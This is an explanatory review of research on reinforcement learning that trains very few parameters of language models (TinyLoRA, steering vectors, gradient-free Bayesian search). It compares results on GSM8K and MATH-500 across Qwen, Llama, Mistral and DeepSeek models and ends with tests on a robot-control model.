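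The way a model chooses its tokens can shift its starting score by 23 points. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction tuning. It solved 64.9% of GSM8K when it sampled each token at random according to its probabilities, and 88.0% when it always took the most probable token (greedy decoding). After GRPO had trained 256 parameters, accuracy with random sampling rose to 80.5%, still below the base model's greedy score. Training four parameters raised sampled accuracy by 6.9 points but lowered greedy accuracy by 1.3 points.

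On this test, much of the benefit came from making random sampling behave more like greedy decoding, which a developer can do by changing a decoding setting. Greedy accuracy on MATH-500 improved by only 0.8 points with four parameters and 3.7 with 16. For the instruction-tuned model that Morris and colleagues used, training up to four parameters changed sampled accuracy by at most 1.2 points on either benchmark. Even LoRA with tens of millions of parameters added only 2.9 points on MATH-500.

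### Why a reward may require less capacity

Morris and colleagues explain the difference between the two training methods by the information each gives the model. A written solution contains the method for solving the problem, and also particular wording, layout and intermediate steps. Nothing in the solution marks which of these features matter, so supervised training has to fit them all, which takes more than a handful of parameters.

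A reward contains at most one bit, so four attempts at a problem provide at most four useful bits, although they may contain hundreds of tokens. The model's wording varies between attempts, and over many attempts features unrelated to success tend to cancel out, while features that lead to correct answers keep getting reinforced. The small amount of useful information can then fit into a small update. Training few parameters also makes the generalisation bound discussed earlier informative, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA for this purpose.

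The GSM8K comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, though, because reinforcement learning used the model's own solutions while supervised training used solutions from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

Evidence from somewhat larger budgets suggests that the source of the solutions matters. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) first trained a teacher model with reinforcement learning. They then froze the original model and trained one vector per selected layer to imitate the teacher. Each vector is added to its layer's output at every token, whatever the input. The vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain on most tasks, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training solutions.

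The vectors did much worse at imitating teachers that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed. When the teacher and student were similar, the vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally well. When they differed more, full fine-tuning did best and the vectors did worst. So a small number of trained parameters can be enough to learn from another model's solutions if that model is similar enough to the student. But these vectors have thousands of entries per layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether imitation would also work with 13 parameters.

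### Does only the style change?

Thirteen parameters cannot store much mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed to solve the problems, and that training mainly changes its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. In their runs on the harder problems, models with more trainable parameters got higher rewards and wrote longer answers.

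In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer, which shifts the layer's output in a fixed direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors contain about 131,000 parameters in total, ten thousand times the budget of 13.

| Model | Before training | Steering vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | Full fine-tuning |
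|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The low starting scores on GSM8K probably reflect the format of the answers, so the large gains may overstate the improvement in ability. The reward required the final answer to appear inside a box command, which untrained base models often do not produce. Kulkarni and colleagues measured 43.9% for the same Llama base model with greedy decoding and a different prompt. The Instruct version, which could already follow such conventions better, gained 21 points.

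The effects of the vectors themselves also suggest a change in style. A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), found that the vector in the last layer acts mainly on the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector in the layer before it raises the probability of words that describe a process and symbols that structure the text. Vectors trained on one model also worked in others from the same family.

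Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared three Qwen models with four versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, the trained model ranked a different next token first at only 1 to 4% of positions. At those positions, its top token was nearly always among the original model's five most probable, with an average rank of about second. Most of these changes occurred where the original model spread its probability across several tokens.

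The researchers then had the original model write solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two differed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which was almost guaranteed because the result is practically the trained model's own solution. A more informative test made these replacements only where the original model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. It affected 1 to 8% of tokens, and accuracy matched the trained model's in one of the four pairs and came close in another. A few choices at uncertain points can therefore account for much of the gain, but they may determine which method the model uses as well as its style.

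### Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek hardly move

If a model must already have the required skill, the result should vary between models. Kulkarni and colleagues tested ten models from four families in 2,098 training runs. Training up to four parameters with GRPO changed the accuracy of the 7-to-8-billion-parameter Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K or MATH-500. The table shows changes in greedy accuracy on GSM8K.

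| Base model | Before training | 4 parameters, GRPO | 4 parameters, Bayesian search | LoRA of rank 32, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | +1.4 | +2.7 | +18.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.4 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +19.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 | +2.1 |

Llama and Mistral gained about 19 points with LoRA, which shows that they could learn from these rewards. DeepSeek learned little even with LoRA, so its result is weaker evidence about small budgets.

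All three models solved only 1 to 3% of the training problems at the start. In at least 90% of GRPO's groups, all four attempts got the same reward and so provided no training signal. But LoRA had the same problem, and the Bayesian search, which uses every attempt, did only slightly better than GRPO. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that TinyLoRA's random subspace probably contains no useful direction for Llama and Mistral.

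However, their TinyLoRA differs from the original. It shares one set of coefficients across all the matrices and uses a formula to set the learning rate, whereas Morris and colleagues varied the sharing and tested several rates. The Bayesian search also covered only the range of values that GRPO could have reached, so better settings may exist outside that range.

Morris and colleagues saw a milder version of the same difference with instruction-tuned models. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trainable parameters but reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500. They suggest that Qwen's architecture or pretraining may be responsible, and that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If it did, part of what looks like efficient learning would be Qwen recovering familiar material.

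Model size also matters. On the six benchmarks, training 16 parameters gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 only 29% of its gain from full fine-tuning, while training 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter version two thirds of its gain.

### Searching for a few numbers without gradients

The Bayesian search that Kulkarni and colleagues used in place of gradients needs only the share of problems that a candidate solves:

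1. Load the model with candidate values for the coefficients and let it attempt 256 problems, once each.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the scores so far. This statistical model estimates the score of untried values and how uncertain each estimate is.
3. Use these estimates to pick the next candidate from a limited region around the best one so far. The region grows after repeated improvements and shrinks after repeated failures.

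One attempt at each of 256 problems gives a more precise score than four attempts at each of 64, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. GRPO, however, needs several attempts per problem to compute its advantages.

The search also uses less computation per attempt because it only generates text. GRPO must then process the text again and compute gradients, for a total of at least four passes through the model per token. This is why the search used less computation overall despite generating more solutions (123,000 against 101,000). The search also needs no more memory than running the model does. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, GRPO could not fit a batch of four solutions for three of the four 7-to-8-billion-parameter designs, while the search could process between 10 and 71 solutions at once.

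The largest gains came on Qwen models. With two coefficients, the search raised Qwen2.5-7B's sampled accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.1 points, and GRPO raised it by 2.2. Unlike GRPO, the search can optimise greedy accuracy directly. On average across the four model families, it overtook GRPO's final greedy accuracy after about 2,000 solutions, although GRPO's gain was only about one point.

The search's advantage began to fade at eight coefficients. With 64 and 256 coefficients, the search became unreliable and generally did worse than GRPO on MATH-500, because the same number of trials could no longer cover the space of possible values.

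### Is there a lower limit?

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about small budgets. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that can already reason step by step, on about 17,400 mathematics problems. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 40.5 to 44.9 with full fine-tuning, 42.5 with LoRA, and 46.6 with DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the magnitude and direction of the adapted weights separately.

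Methods with smaller budgets did worse. VeRA, which freezes LoRA's matrices at random values and trains only scaling vectors, scored 40.7, practically the same as without training. Training only the normalisation layers gave 41.8, and (IA)³ gave 22.3. Yin and colleagues conclude that there is an "expressivity floor", a minimum number of trainable parameters below which a model cannot acquire complex reasoning.

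The (IA)³ score is poor evidence for such a floor. Leaving its scaling factors at their starting value of one would have preserved the score of 40.5. Having too few parameters could explain a lack of improvement but not a loss of 18 points, so something must have gone wrong in training.

The learning rate could also explain VeRA's result. The main comparison used a rate of 0.00001 for every method, but smaller budgets usually need higher rates. Over 1,024 updates at this rate, each parameter can move by about 0.01. Morris and colleagues tried seven rates, up to 0.0002, for each budget and chose the best. They found no abrupt limit on a larger model.

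In one of Yin and colleagues' comparisons, the choice of directions mattered more than the number of parameters. PiSSA, the equally large LoRA variant that starts from the weights' strongest directions, fell to 0.2. Yin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning works mainly through other directions. TinyLoRA's success on Qwen does not fit this explanation easily, because TinyLoRA changes the weights only along their strongest directions.

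### Few problems, but millions of parameters

A model can also learn the behaviour produced by reinforcement learning from much less data. Akgül and colleagues selected 100 problems at random, had a teacher model trained with reinforcement learning solve them, and recorded its probabilities for the most likely tokens at every position. They then trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on the original model to match those probabilities. In all four pairs of Qwen models, the adapted model matched its teacher on GSM8K and MATH-500.

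The adapter had 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the model, or about 20 million for Qwen2.5-7B. Counting only the 100 problems also underestimates the information available, because the teacher provides probabilities for every token of every solution. The teachers had trained on thousands of problems, and the experiment shows that a student can copy the result of that training from a small sample.

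Akgül and colleagues also developed ReasonMaxxer, a method that needs no such teacher. The original model attempts 150 problems 20 times each, and the method keeps 50 that the model solved on some attempts but not others. It then trains a rank-32 adapter at the tokens where the model was uncertain, making the choices in correct solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely. At all other tokens, it keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

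For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 70.6%. Two published models trained from the same base with full reinforcement learning scored 65.6% and 73.2%. Akgül and colleagues estimate the cost at $5, compared with $600 and $6,300 for the two published models. On Mistral-7B, the average over six benchmarks rose only from 5.6% to 8.9%, so the difference between model families appears here too.

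On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, training only on correct solutions raised MATH-500 accuracy from 29.8% to 39.8%, while training on both correct and incorrect solutions raised it to 50.2%. This supports the idea that rewards help by marking what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

ReasonMaxxer comes closer to few-shot learning than TinyLoRA does, but it still uses 150 problems with known answers, another 50 for validation, and millions of trained parameters. Neither Akgül et al. nor Morris et al. trained only tens of parameters on a small set of problems.

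### Tests outside mathematics

Morris and colleagues limit their claims to mathematics. Cai and colleagues' vectors also worked on science questions, programming and following instructions, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Their experiments also suggest that a restricted search can succeed because many different solutions exist, which makes a small subspace more likely to contain one that works. On a science benchmark, they trained one set of vectors, then another that had to be perpendicular to the first in every layer, and so on. The first set reached 67.5% accuracy, and the eighth still reached 62.0%.

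A fixed vector worked well in the early and middle layers but poorly near the output, where few layers remain to turn the same shift into different effects for different inputs. Letting the vector's strength vary with each token improved the results near the output, but adding a similar number of parameters without this flexibility did not help.

In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) tested TinyLoRA on an actual change of style. Their frozen 7-billion-parameter model controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained between 8 and 384 parameters to make the arm carry objects higher while still completing its task. Adding the word "high" to the instruction had almost no effect.

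With eight parameters, the arm carried objects only about 5 millimetres higher. With 256 parameters and an evolutionary search, it carried them 120 and 135 millimetres higher on the two training tasks, with a success rate of 92%. On a similar task not used in training, it carried them 74 millimetres higher, with a success rate of 80%. Training took about 61,000 simulated attempts, so this was not few-shot either.

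Even with this small budget, training damaged the model's other skills. Average success on the eight tasks outside the training set fell from 96% to 24%. GRPO with the same number of parameters did less damage. The model it trained raised objects by 65 millimetres on average, and success on the other tasks fell to 54%. Multiplying the 256 numbers trained with GRPO by 0.6 kept half of the gain in height and restored success on the other tasks to 93%, with no further training.
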